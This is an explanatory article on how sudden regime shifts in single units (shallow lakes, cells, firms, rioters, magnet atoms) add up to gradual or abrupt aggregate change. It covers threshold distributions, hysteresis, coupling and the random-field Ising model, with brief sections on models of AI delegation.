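# How differences between places and sectors turn sudden local shifts into gradual overall change

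## What are regime shifts, thresholds and aggregates?

A regime shift is a large, lasting change in a system from one self-maintaining state to another. Ecologists use the term for lakes that turn from clear to murky, coral reefs that become overgrown with algae, and savannah that becomes thicket. Physicists and economists study similar changes, such as a magnet flipping direction or a firm dropping one technology for another. In many of these cases, the system changed quickly even though the conditions around it changed slowly.

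Most statistics, however, describe totals over many such systems, like the vegetated area of a region or the output of an industry. If every part switches suddenly but at a different time, the total may change steadily and show no sign of the sudden shifts. To see when this happens, it helps to start with a single system, and shallow lakes are perhaps the best-documented example.

### A lake with two states

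Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands was formed in 1957, when engineers reclaimed land from a larger lake. It covers about 3,050 hectares and averages only 1.5 metres deep. At first the bottom was visible everywhere, even in summer, and stoneworts (large algae that grow like underwater plants) formed meadows on it. Then phosphorus flowed in from waste-water treatment plants and streams that drain farmland. By the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone, and blooms of cyanobacteria clouded the water all year.

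Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed the lake's long-term records in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (2007). They found that the plant-dominated state disappeared when total phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned only when phosphorus fell below 0.10.

Ecologists explain this gap by positive feedback, in which a change sets off effects that push it further in the same direction. Underwater plants need light, and they help keep the water clear enough for light to reach them. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how the plants take up nutrients, hold the sediment in place and shelter *Daphnia* (water fleas that graze on algae) from fish. Without plants, the fish eat the *Daphnia* and stir up the mud as they search for food, so the water stays too dark for plants to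 come back. Over a middle range of nutrient levels, the same lake can therefore stay either clear with plants or turbid without them, and these two conditions are called alternative stable states. Because plant and animal populations always fluctuate, *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer and Carpenter, 2003) suggests "regime" as a better term.

### The fold bifurcation

Positive feedback produces two states only if it is strong enough. How strong is easiest to see in the minimal model that Scheffer and colleagues give in their 2001 review:

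dx/dt = a − bx + r f(x)

Here x is the nutrients suspended in algae, which make the water turbid. The term a is the nutrient load from outside, bx is the rate at which nutrients leave the water, and r f(x) is the rate at which the lake recycles nutrients. Recycling is weak when x is low and rises steeply around a level h, as described by the function f(x) = xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ). A larger exponent p makes the rise steeper.

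Without recycling, there is only one equilibrium, x = a/b, so doubling the load doubles the turbidity. Two stable states are possible only if recycling, at its steepest, increases faster with x than removal does, which means the maximum of r f′(x) must exceed b.

In a hypothetical lake, b, r and h all equal 1 and p equals 8. At a load of 0.5, the lake can settle in a clear state at x = 0.50 or a turbid state at x = 1.45. Between them, at x = 1, is an unstable balance point. If x starts slightly below this point, it falls to the clear state, and if it starts slightly above, it rises to the turbid state. As the load rises, the clear state and the balance point move towards each other. At a load of about 0.66 they meet and vanish, and x climbs from about 0.77 to about 1.64 although the load has barely changed.

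Mathematicians call this meeting a fold bifurcation, because the graph of resting states against load folds back on itself there. The nutrient load is the driver, the slowly changing outside condition that pushes the system to switch. The threshold is the driver's value when the switch happens, here 0.66.

The water stays turbid when the load returns to 0.65. It clears only when the load falls to about 0.39, where the turbid state meets the balance point in a second fold. Hysteresis is this need to bring the driver back past the original threshold to reverse the shift.

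A lake can also tip before the driver reaches the threshold, if a disturbance carries it over the balance point. In the numerical example, a clear lake at a load of 0.5 tips only if something raises x by 0.50. At a load of 0.65, the water is still fairly clear, but a rise of about 0.11 is enough. This may have happened to Lake Apopka in Florida. Changes in the surrounding farmland had gradually made the lake more vulnerable, and a hurricane that wiped out its water plants in 1947 probably triggered the collapse.

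Lake Veluwe broadly followed the model's pattern, but the details differ. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre per year to about 1. Algae declined promptly, but the water did not become clearer. Ibelings and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, which together kept sediment in suspension, and less to internal recycling of phosphorus, the feedback in the equation. Clear water returned across the lake in 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The fold therefore describes the lake's behaviour well but is a poorer guide to how to restore it. Ibelings and colleagues caution that field data alone cannot formally establish cause and effect.

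### Why recovery slows near a threshold

Storms, cold spells and other small disturbances constantly push a lake away from its resting point. How fast it returns depends on b − r f′(x), the slope of removal minus the slope of recycling. Far from the fold, removal has the steeper slope and the disturbance fades quickly. Closer to the fold, the gap between the slopes shrinks and recovery slows, which is called critical slowing down. At the fold the slopes are equal, so nothing pulls the lake back. In the example above, the recovery rate falls from 0.93 at a load of 0.5 to 0.35 at a load of 0.65, and to zero at the threshold.

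It matters because it may be detectable before the collapse, even when the average state has hardly changed. In 2009 Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, set out two statistics that should rise:

- **Variance** is the average squared distance of measurements from their mean. It should rise because each disturbance is still present when the next one arrives, so their effects accumulate.
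- **Autocorrelation** is the correlation between successive measurements in a series. It should rise because a system that recovers slowly is still close to where it was at the previous measurement.

Short formulas relate both the variance and the correlation between successive states to the recovery rate. In a simulated harvested population, raising the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6 brought the system close to its fold. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rose from 0.016 to 0.091, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90. Such a trend is an early-warning signal.

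The signal is less specific than its name implies. Slowing down also occurs before steep changes that involve no fold. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Anticipating critical transitions*, point out that a fall in temperature can also slow a system. A sudden large shock from outside may come with no warning. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* reports that most of the signals performed poorly in nine long-term lake monitoring datasets.

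### Changes that do not fit the picture

Many systems change without shifting to a second state. Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, gives the example of an elastic band, which stretches a little more with each pull and regains its shape on release. Deep lakes may respond smoothly to nutrients even where shallow lakes shift abruptly. Other systems change steeply around a certain level of the driver but retrace the same path when the driver falls, so they have a threshold without hysteresis.

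Sudden changes can also occur without a slow driver reaching a fold. The driver itself may jump. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, review several further routes: a driver that changes too fast for the system to keep up, random noise that pushes the system across a boundary, and a single large shock. They add that a system already past its threshold may stay near its old state for a long time before it moves.

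For these reasons, a jump in a time series is only weak evidence for alternative stable states. Even an apparent hysteresis loop can mislead, because any system that responds slowly relative to its driver will trace one. The most convincing cases combine repeated shifts, a known feedback, and a model in which that feedback is strong enough to produce alternative stable states.

### From one lake to many

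In a region with many lakes, each lake is a unit, meaning one part of a larger system. The region's total area of clear water is an aggregate, meaning the total or weighted average over all units. Lakes differ in depth, fish and sediment, so they shift at different nutrient levels. The threshold spread is how much these levels vary, usually given as a standard deviation.

Suppose a region has 100 lakes of equal size, with thresholds evenly spaced between 0.10 and 0.30 milligrams of phosphorus per litre (a standard deviation of about 0.06). If phosphorus rises everywhere by 0.002 milligrams per litre a year, one lake turns murky each year, and the clear-water area shrinks steadily by one percentage point a year for a century. A total can therefore change gradually even when every part of it changes suddenly. If all the thresholds lay within 0.002 milligrams per litre of one another, the same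 rise in phosphorus would turn the whole region murky within about a year.

This arithmetic assumes that the lakes switch independently, but units often affect one another. A turbid lake may drain into its neighbour, and a failing bank may cause its creditors to fail. Coupling is the degree to which a switch in one unit makes other units more likely to switch. In their 2012 review, Scheffer and colleagues argue that units which differ and have few connections tend to produce gradual change overall. Similar, closely connected units may instead resist change up to a critical point and then shift together. Connections can also hide the risk of a collective shift, because neighbouring units help repair local damage for a while. Caribbean reefs recovered from repeated storms and were considered resilient until they collapsed in the 1980s.

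Real lakes follow less uniform patterns than the hundred imaginary ones. Soranno, Hanly and colleagues (2025), in *Abrupt changes in algal biomass of thousands of US lakes*, used satellite data to follow 24,452 lakes over 34 years. They placed 66% in classes with abrupt changes in algae, 26% in classes with steady trends, and 8% in a class with no pattern. Climate caused changes in algae in about a third of the lakes. Most of those lakes changed abruptly but temporarily, and only 13% of them had the potential for regime shifts, so it is still disputed how common true thresholds are in nature. Gilarranz, Narwani and colleagues (2022), in *Regime shifts, trends, and variability of lake productivity at a global scale*, also found few regime shifts among 1,015 lakes, though the number rose over time.

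Researchers choose what to treat as a unit. Between 1986 and 1995, Lake Veluwe had clear water above its stonewort beds and turbid water in its deeper parts. The monitoring team routinely measured transparency in the shipping channel, the deepest part of the lake. Those readings alone would have given little sign that the shallows had begun to recover.

### Firms, occupations and AI delegation

The same terms can be applied, with some caution, to economies. A firm may keep an old production method as the price of a new one falls, then convert a whole plant at once. It may not convert back if the price rises again, because it has retrained its staff and sold its old machines. In this example, the firm is the unit, the price is the driver, and industry output is the aggregate. An occupation can also be a unit if its members tend to adopt a practice together because training, software and clients'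 expectations change with it.

One reason for current interest in the subject is the capability of artificial intelligence. AI delegation means handing an AI system a task or decision that people previously handled themselves. Asking a chatbot for advice and then doing the work oneself does not count. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task, and contrasts systems that answer with systems that act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also requires the transfer of responsibility and accountability. A definition based only on who carries out the task suits measurement better, because that is easier to observe.

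Several models imply that delegation could have two stable states, as a lake does. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), people choose between working alone and working with AI, and they tend to copy whoever does better. Working alone builds skill, and relying on AI erodes it, which makes working alone less rewarding and pushes more people towards AI. But as more people use AI, their outputs also become more alike and lose value, which has the opposite effect. Two stable states exist only if the effect of losing skill outweighs the effect of similar outputs by a sufficient margin.

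In the main example, fully skilled unaided work has a value of 1. AI adoption stays low until the baseline benefit of AI reaches about 0.925, then jumps. It falls back only when the benefit drops to about 0.325.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, find something similar for a single learner. If the share of tasks delegated is fixed, skill settles at one level. If the share responds to how well the AI performs, the learner can end up with either high skill and little delegation or low skill and heavy delegation. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) adds a form of hysteresis in which removing the AI does not by itself restore lost human capacity, so recovery may require deliberate retraining. These results are theoretical, so they give a reason to look for sudden switches in firms and occupations but no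 evidence yet that they occur.

Delegation may also come in degrees. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, notes that researchers increasingly treat decision authority as a continuum between people and machines. A company might let software suggest orders, then place small ones, then place all of them. If most organisations move through such stages slowly, the elastic band is a better model than the lake. A national figure for AI delegation that climbs by a few points a year can't show which model is right, because it would look the same whether every occupation delegated slightly more each year or a few switched almost completely.

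## How do many sudden local shifts add up to a gradual total?

The hundred imaginary lakes had evenly spaced thresholds, so their clear-water area shrank in a straight line. Thresholds are rarely so evenly spaced. More often, many units switch near a middle value of the driver and fewer switch far from it, so the total follows a curve. If the units do not influence one another, the thresholds alone determine the curve's shape.

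### The total as a count of thresholds

Suppose there are N units of equal size, and unit i switches when the driver c reaches its threshold hᵢ. The switched share S is then a simple count:

S(c) = (number of units with hᵢ ≤ c) / N = F(c)

F is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, meaning the fraction of them at or below a given value. If the driver rises slightly, from c to c + dc, only units with thresholds in that interval switch. Their share is f(c) dc, where f is the density of thresholds, a measure of how concentrated they are near c. The slope of the aggregate is therefore f(c), which does not depend on how abruptly a single unit switches.

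In a hypothetical system of 1,000 equal units, the thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. When the driver reaches 40, 16% of the units have switched, rising to 50% at 50 and 84% at 60. Hastings and colleagues use the term "fragmented tipping" when some parts of a biome have shifted and others have not. The share of switched units rises fastest at 50, where the slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), with σ the standard deviation, or about 4 percentage points for each increase of 1 in the driver. The total rises in 1,000 steps, but each is only a tenth of a percentage point. If the standard deviation is 1 instead, the steepest slope is about 40 percentage points for each increase of 1, and nearly every unit switches between 47 and 53.

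*Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2013) derives the same result for people who choose independently between two options. Halving the threshold spread doubles the steepest slope and halves the width of the steep stretch. In a demand curve, for example, each person either buys a product or does not, but sales rise smoothly as the price falls because people differ in what they will pay. Economists who study how innovations spread call this the moving equilibrium model.

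Even identical units can produce a gradual total if they face different conditions. For example, a lake beside farmland receives more phosphorus than one in a forest. If the local driver at unit i is c + dᵢ, the unit switches when c reaches hᵢ − dᵢ, so this difference replaces the threshold hᵢ in the formula.

### Gradual over what period?

The curve so far plots the total against the driver, but most statistics plot it against time. If thresholds are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the driver must rise by 2.56σ for the share that has switched to go from 10% to 90%. If the driver rises at speed v, this transition lasts 2.56σ/v. At 2 points a year, that is about 13 years when σ is 10 points and 1.3 years when σ is 1 point.

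Whether the change looks gradual also depends on how often it is measured. With the wide spread, the switched share changes by at most 8 percentage points between annual surveys. With the narrow spread, it can change by 68 points in a year, but monthly surveys would show changes of at most about 7 points, so a monthly record of the narrow case looks about as smooth as a yearly record of the wide one. "Gradual" means that the driver moves through only a small part of the threshold spread between measurements.

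Few drivers of change move at a constant speed. In *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space*, Kandler and Steele (2009) model a product whose price falls exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each person buys once the price falls below a threshold set by their income, so the rate of adoption is the density of thresholds at the current price multiplied by the speed at which the price is falling. Income inequality therefore determines how widely the thresholds are spread. They measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when a few people earn nearly everything. If the price halves every five years, their equations imply that adoption takes about 14 years to rise from 10% to 90% at a Gini coefficient of 0.375, and about 10 years at 0.273.

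How gradual a change appears also depends on what one counts. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, use the same 10% to 90% interval to compare the speed of changes in technology. One of their examples is the catalytic converter, which cleans car exhaust. After regulation required it, every new car had one within a year, but it took 10 years to reach 80% of the cars on American roads and 20 years to reach 98%. Because owners scrap their old cars at different times, a sudden change in sales led to a slow change in the fleet. Grubler and colleagues add that totals over several markets move more slowly than single markets and can hide opposite trends. When they wrote, nuclear power was growing in China, stable in the United States and declining in Germany.

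### The way back

Smoothing removes the jump from the total but not the hysteresis. Suppose each of the 1,000 units has a return threshold 20 points below its original one. The driver rises until every unit has switched, and then falls. A unit with original threshold hᵢ returns only when the driver drops below hᵢ − 20, so the share still switched at driver level c is F(c + 20).

| Driver | Switched while the driver rises | Still switched while the driver falls |
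|---|---|---|
| 60 | 84% | over 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 98% |
| 40 | 16% | 84% |
| 30 | 2% | 50% |
| 20 | under 1% | 16% |

Both curves are smooth, and they lie 20 points apart. At a driver value of 40, the total may be 16% or 84%, depending on whether the driver has been rising or falling. Someone who had only watched the driver rise would have seen no sign of this difference.

A partial reversal is easier to misread. If the driver rises to 50 and then falls, half of the units have switched by the time it turns. These units have thresholds of 50 or less, so their return thresholds are 30 or less, and the total stays at 50% until the driver falls to 30. An official who cut the driver from 50 to 35 would see no recovery and might conclude that the damage was permanent, although every unit could still recover.

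In *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems* (2005), Van Nes and Scheffer found the same lasting hysteresis in simulated habitat patches. The behavior of groups of firms can similarly depend on past prices.

In *Multistable and multistep dynamics in neutrophil differentiation*, Chang, Oh and colleagues (2006) used the chemical DMSO to turn immature human blood cells into neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. Some cultures received increasing doses, while others began fully treated and then received lower doses for a week. The share of cells carrying a marker of maturity depended on this history. Cultures with falling doses had the same share of marked cells at a DMSO concentration about 0.2 percentage points lower than cultures with rising doses. The true gap was probably wider, because cells that had reverted began dividing again and diluted the mature ones.

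### When one unit outweighs the rest

So far every unit has counted equally. If unit i instead has weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to 1, the total jumps by wᵢ when that unit switches.

If one unit has 20% of the total weight and a threshold of 50, and the other 999 share the remaining 80%, the total jumps from 40% to 60% when the driver reaches 50. The small units together add at most 3.2 percentage points for each increase of 1 in the driver, so the driver must rise by about 6 for them to add as much as the large unit adds at once. At 2 points a year, that takes about three years. The large unit's jump would be easy to see in annual data.

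The effective number of units, 1/Σwᵢ², is therefore a better guide to how smooth a total will be than the actual number. The two are equal when all weights are equal, but in this example the effective number is only about 25 for 1,000 units. If thresholds are drawn at random from the same distribution, the total at its midpoint typically differs from the smooth curve by 0.5 divided by the square root of the effective number. The difference is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 equal units and 10 points in this example.

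Weights often decline steadily from a few large units to many small ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a model in which the units are skills that a neural network learns in training. The network's overall error is the summed frequency of the skills it has not yet learned. Each skill appears suddenly and removes error equal to its frequency. If there are 1,000 skills and their frequency is inversely proportional to their rank, learning the most common one removes 13% of the initial error, the tenth removes 1.3%, and the hundredth removes 0.13%. Only the early jumps are visible in the total, even though the network learns every skill just as abruptly.

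### Why the curve cannot show what the units did

A set of 1,000 identical units with no threshold can produce the same total as the 1,000 switching units. Each unit moves gradually from 0 to 1 as the driver rises, and its state at driver value c is F(c). At 40, every unit is 16% of the way across, and at 50 every unit is halfway. Because the units are identical, their average is also F(c). The two totals match at every value of the driver, so even perfectly precise data on the total cannot show which kind of unit produced it.

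A mixture of gradual change within units and differences in timing between them can produce the same aggregate curve as sudden switching alone. Suppose each unit follows a gradual bell-curve transition with a standard deviation of s, and the midpoints of these transitions have a standard deviation of τ across units. The aggregate then has a standard deviation of √(s² + τ²). Sudden switching (s = 0, τ = 10), fully gradual change with identical midpoints (s = 10, τ = 0) and a mixture (s = 6, τ = 8) therefore all give the same curve. Psychologists have long known this problem from learning experiments. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) cite Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves can lie behind one average.

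A good fit to a threshold model is weak evidence for thresholds, because the model can exactly reproduce any total that never falls as the driver rises. It only needs to use the observed curve as the threshold distribution F. Kandler and Steele show that the S-shaped adoption curve is consistent with either differences in income or imitation between people.

The shape of an adoption curve can still rule out a few explanations. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, Young (2016) considers people who delay only because they are slow to act, each with a constant chance of adopting in any given period. However much these chances differ between people, total adoption is fastest at the start and then slows. An S-shaped curve speeds up first, so this kind of delay alone cannot explain it. Young cautions that such tests do not replace good data on individuals.

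### Looking below the total

One remedy is to measure thresholds independently. Economic historians explained the spread of mechanical reapers, which harvest grain, by arguing that a reaper paid for itself only on farms above a certain acreage. Combined with records of farm sizes, this theory can be used to predict which farms should have bought a reaper, as well as how many. Olmstead and Rhode (1995) compared the theory with data on early buyers and found a surprisingly large number of small farms among them. Farmers had formed cooperative arrangements and local markets for the use of reapers. The individual farm was therefore often the wrong unit of analysis, and a national count of reapers could not have shown this.

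Another way to tell whether units change gradually or switch is to take a snapshot of them all partway through. Most will be at intermediate values if they move gradually and together, whereas switching produces two clusters, one growing as the other shrinks. In the blood-cell experiment by Chang and colleagues, the average level of the maturity marker rose gradually over seven days of treatment. But the individual cells formed two groups, one with little of the marker and one with a lot, which were about equal in size on day 3. Yet when the team isolated cells that had not switched and treated them again, these turned out to be already primed to mature, so something else in the cells had changed before the marker did.

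Where units can be followed over time, their individual curves are better evidence than the average curve. In *Revisiting Hebb*, Musfeld and Oberauer (2026) studied how people learn a list that recurs, unannounced, among lists they see only once. Average recall improves a little with each repetition, and for decades researchers took this to mean that memory strengthens gradually. Musfeld and Oberauer fitted a separate curve to each person in two experiments with about 300 people each. Those who learned the list typically showed no improvement for a while and then improved quickly, and many others never improved.

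Smith and Ell used a simpler method. They lined up everyone's results on the moment when that person began to succeed. They first tried this on 50 simulated learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect answers at a different time. The ordinary average rose smoothly, but the realigned average showed the jump. Real people learning to sort images by a rule went from 56% correct before that moment to 97% after it. This method can exaggerate a jump, because a lucky streak may look like the start of success. Smith and Ell checked for this with simulated learners of known ability and found that the exaggeration explained almost none of the change.

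The same average curve also arises if identical units switch by chance and become more likely to switch as the driver rises. Repeating the same push can test for this. In *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024) gave ground beetles up to three equal doses of insecticide about a month apart. Beetles that survive one dose should survive the next if each has a fixed tolerance, whereas each dose should kill a similar fraction if death is a matter of chance.

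Among beetles from unsprayed meadows, the three doses killed 54%, 19% and 7%. The second figure was close to the 14% death rate among beetles given only the solvent, which favours fixed tolerances. The third adds little because only 15 beetles received that dose. Beetles from regularly sprayed oilseed rape fields died at similar rates after the first two doses, 28% and 33%. Sowa and colleagues suggest that earlier spraying had already killed the sensitive beetles and left a population with similar tolerances. But beetles with fixed tolerances should survive a repeated dose however similar they are, so chance or lingering damage from the first dose must also have played some part. Formal models based on the two hypotheses did not clearly favour either one in either group of beetles.

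Even in finer data, a sudden change may combine several smaller ones. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research that divided a language model's average error by type of example and found sudden improvements that the average had concealed. But it adds that a jump on one task could still reflect several partial changes inside the network. Conversely, a steady improvement in a lake's average clarity may come from bays clearing one at a time.

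## When does mutual influence make the total jump after all?

The totals described so far change smoothly because the units do not influence each other. But people buy phones, for example, partly because their friends have them. If such influence is strong enough, the total can jump even when the units are very different.

### A riot of a hundred or a riot of one

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 then joins in, and those two are enough to bring in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 people are rioting.

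If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

The same reasoning works for any crowd. Let r(t) be the share of people rioting at step t, and let F again be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below a given value. Everyone with a threshold of r(t) or less riots at the next step, so

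r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) put the condition for a complete riot in terms of head counts. At every size L that the riot passes through, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less. The altered crowd fails this test at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

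### The condition for a jump

Granovetter's rioters respond only to one another. Most units respond to an outside driver too. Suppose that every switched unit adds the same small amount to the driver that the other units feel, and that all units together add K. A unit then switches when c + KS reaches its threshold, where c is the driver and S is the share that has already switched:

S = F(c + KS)

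K measures the coupling on the same scale as the driver. If K is 20 and all the other units switch, this affects the remaining unit as much as a rise of 20 in the driver would.

When the driver rises by a small amount dc, some units switch and S rises by dS. The other units therefore feel a total rise of dc + K dS. The share of units with thresholds in that interval is the density f times its length, so dS = f (dc + K dS). Solving for the slope of the total gives

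dS/dc = f / (1 − Kf)

Without coupling, the slope is f, as before. Coupling makes the denominator smaller and the slope steeper, most of all where thresholds are densest. If K times the peak density reaches 1, the slope there becomes infinite, and if that product exceeds 1, the total jumps.

For normally distributed thresholds, the peak density is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the critical K is σ√(2π), or about 2.5 standard deviations. The table uses the earlier example, in which thresholds have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the critical K is about 25. The last column is for a driver that rises by 2 a year.

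| Coupling K | Steepest slope (percentage points per 1 of driver) | Years from 10% to 90% switched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 40 | Jump from 17% to 99% | Under 1 |

Raising the coupling K from 0 to 12.5 adds 4 points to the steepest slope, while raising it from 12.5 to 20 adds 12 points. A moderate increase in coupling may therefore have little effect on a total when coupling is weak, but a large effect when it is already strong.

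The jump also brings hysteresis. With K at 40, the total jumps up when the driver reaches 33.7 and drops back only when the driver falls to 26.3. Each unit in this example has no hysteresis on its own and would switch back at its original threshold, but the units that have switched keep one another in that state. The group behaves like the single lake described earlier, with mutual influence in place of recycled phosphorus, and the jump is again a fold bifurcation.

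### How the shape of the distribution matters

The figure of 2.5 standard deviations applies only to the bell curve. The hundred imaginary lakes had evenly spaced thresholds, so the density is the same everywhere. Their critical K is therefore the full width of the range, 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, or about 3.5 standard deviations. If murky lakes drain into the others and K is 0.10, the region turns murky in 50 years instead of a century, still at a steady rate. If K is 0.20, the first lake to turn sets off all the rest.

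Clusters of similar units lower the critical K, so the total can jump even when the overall spread of thresholds is large. If half of the units have thresholds near 30 and half near 70, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group, the overall standard deviation is about 20. The rule for the bell curve would then give a critical K of about 51, but the true value is about 15 because thresholds are so dense within each group. At a K of 20, the total jumps twice, by about 36 percentage points each time.

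*Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007) studies buyers who influence one another and differ in what they will pay. Above a critical ratio of influence to the standard deviation of what buyers will pay, a product can have either high or low demand at the same price, even if the distribution has a single peak. The boundaries between one and several equilibria depend on only a few broad features of the distribution, such as its number of peaks and whether it has fixed limits.

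In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the share of other people who must switch before that person does. Suppose that everyone's threshold lies between 0% and 100%, with nobody certain to switch and nobody certain to refuse. On this scale K is 1, and the density of thresholds averages exactly 1. Unless the thresholds are perfectly even, the density must exceed 1 somewhere, so a slow driver that lowers everyone's threshold will produce a jump. A smooth total requires some people whom the others cannot sway. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping* allows for this by separating people who are certain to act from those who might, but its model still produces folds and hysteresis.

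### The random-field Ising model and its avalanches

Physicists call this model the random-field Ising model and developed it to explain hysteresis in magnets. Each atom points either up or down. It responds to an outside magnetic field (the driver), a fixed random field of its own (which sets its threshold), and the other atoms (the coupling). In the simplest version, called mean-field, each atom responds to the average of all the others. The critical values are different if atoms influence only their neighbours.

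*Hysteresis and hierarchies* describes how the atoms in a magnet flip as the outside field slowly rises. They flip in limited groups if the random fields vary widely, but if the random fields vary less, a single flip eventually sets off an avalanche that sweeps through the whole magnet.

An atom that points down pulls the others down as strongly as an atom that points up pulls them up, so influence can delay a change. In the example with K at 40, the jump comes at a driver of 53.7 instead of 33.7 if unswitched units hold the others back in this way. By then, 64% of the units would have switched without any coupling, but only 17% have, and the rest follow almost at once.

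This symmetry also explains why published critical values differ. Physicists give each atom a state of −1 or +1, so the average state m equals 2S − 1. They write the influence as Jm, which equals 2JS − J, so K is twice J. A critical K of 2.5 standard deviations is therefore a critical J of 1.25. Bouchaud gives 2.5 for J in his text, but the condition he derives for the critical point implies 1.25. *Hysteresis, Avalanches, and Disorder Induced Critical Scaling* reports a critical standard deviation of 0.798J, which also puts the critical J at about 1.25 standard deviations.

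The model also shows how a jump develops from single switches. When one of N units switches, it raises the driver that the others feel by K/N. On average, Nf × K/N = Kf units have thresholds in that interval, and they switch too. This average, Kf, is the branching ratio. Each of the new switches causes Kf more, so a single switch leads on average to an avalanche of

1 + Kf + (Kf)² + … = 1 / (1 − Kf)

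units in total. This is also the factor by which coupling steepens the slope. The driver switches some units directly, and each of them takes an average avalanche with it.

With K at 20, the branching ratio at the steepest point is 0.8 and the average avalanche contains five units. About 45% of avalanches stop at the first unit, while about 5% involve more than 20. In a system of 1,000 units, an avalanche of 20 moves the total by only two percentage points, so the curve still looks fairly smooth. Above a branching ratio of 1, each switch causes more than one other on average, and an avalanche can grow until no units close to switching are left.

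Granovetter's original crowd has a branching ratio of exactly 1 throughout. Each new rioter brings in exactly one more, so one missing person is enough to stop the riot.

Coupling does not require imitation. Bouchaud compares the model to a bundle of fibres that share a load. When the weakest fibre breaks, the others must carry more, and some may break as well. Organisations that share an AI model may also be coupled without copying one another.

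### Why a wider spread can help a change to start

One of Granovetter's results seems to contradict the idea that a wide spread of thresholds prevents jumps. He gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 and varied only the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of up to about 12.2, no more than about six people riot, but just above that value nearly all of them do.

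This is because a wider spread means that more people have very low thresholds, so a change can start earlier, and fewer have thresholds near the middle, so the change is less abrupt. Granovetter held the driver fixed, which shows only whether a riot starts. Both effects appear when the driver rises. The next table again uses a mean threshold of 50 and a K of 40.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Driver at which the total jumps | Size of the jump |
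|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.8 | From 6% to nearly 100% |
| 10 | 33.7 | From 17% to 99% |
| 15 | 30.2 | From 36% to 76% |
| 16 or more | None | None |

Chance affects what happens in small groups. Granovetter imagined a city where thresholds are evenly spread and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of such crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. In another 14%, one person starts and nobody follows. Two cities with the same population of potential rioters could therefore have very different histories. When Granovetter gave extra weight to friends in his simulations, the most common outcome for the crowd with evenly spread thresholds was usually a single rioter.

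This sensitivity may partly result from the unrealistic assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let each person's chance of joining rise smoothly around the threshold, so people acted against it about 3% of the time on average. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, although they had expected the extra randomness to increase it. Someone occasionally joins too early and fills a gap that would have stopped the riot. Such mistakes can also start a riot in a crowd with too few instigators. Both effects grow with the size of the group, so a single missing person is less likely to matter in a large population than in Granovetter's square.

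### Birth rates, mobile phones and applause

Coupling is hard to detect in a single curve. A steepest slope of 20 percentage points could come from coupled units with a threshold spread of 10 and a K of 20, or from independent units with a spread of 2. Michard and Bouchaud therefore compared the same change across several populations in *Theory of collective opinion shifts* (2005).

They plotted the speed of each change over time and measured the height h and width w of the resulting peak. If populations differ only in threshold spread and have no mutual influence, h is proportional to w⁻¹, as in the earlier examples. For populations close to the critical coupling, the random-field Ising model predicts that halving the coupling's remaining distance from its critical value doubles the peak's height and narrows it by a factor of about 2.8. In that case h is proportional to w^(−2/3), so a peak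 half as wide is about 1.6 times as high, rather than twice.

The first dataset covered the fall in birth rates in twelve European countries between 1950 and 2000. West Germany had a high, narrow peak, while Portugal's was low and broad. The fitted exponent was 0.71, with an error of 0.11. Mobile phone use in five European countries between 1994 and 2003 gave 0.62, with an error of 0.07. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures, but its main text and Bouchaud's later review agree on them.)

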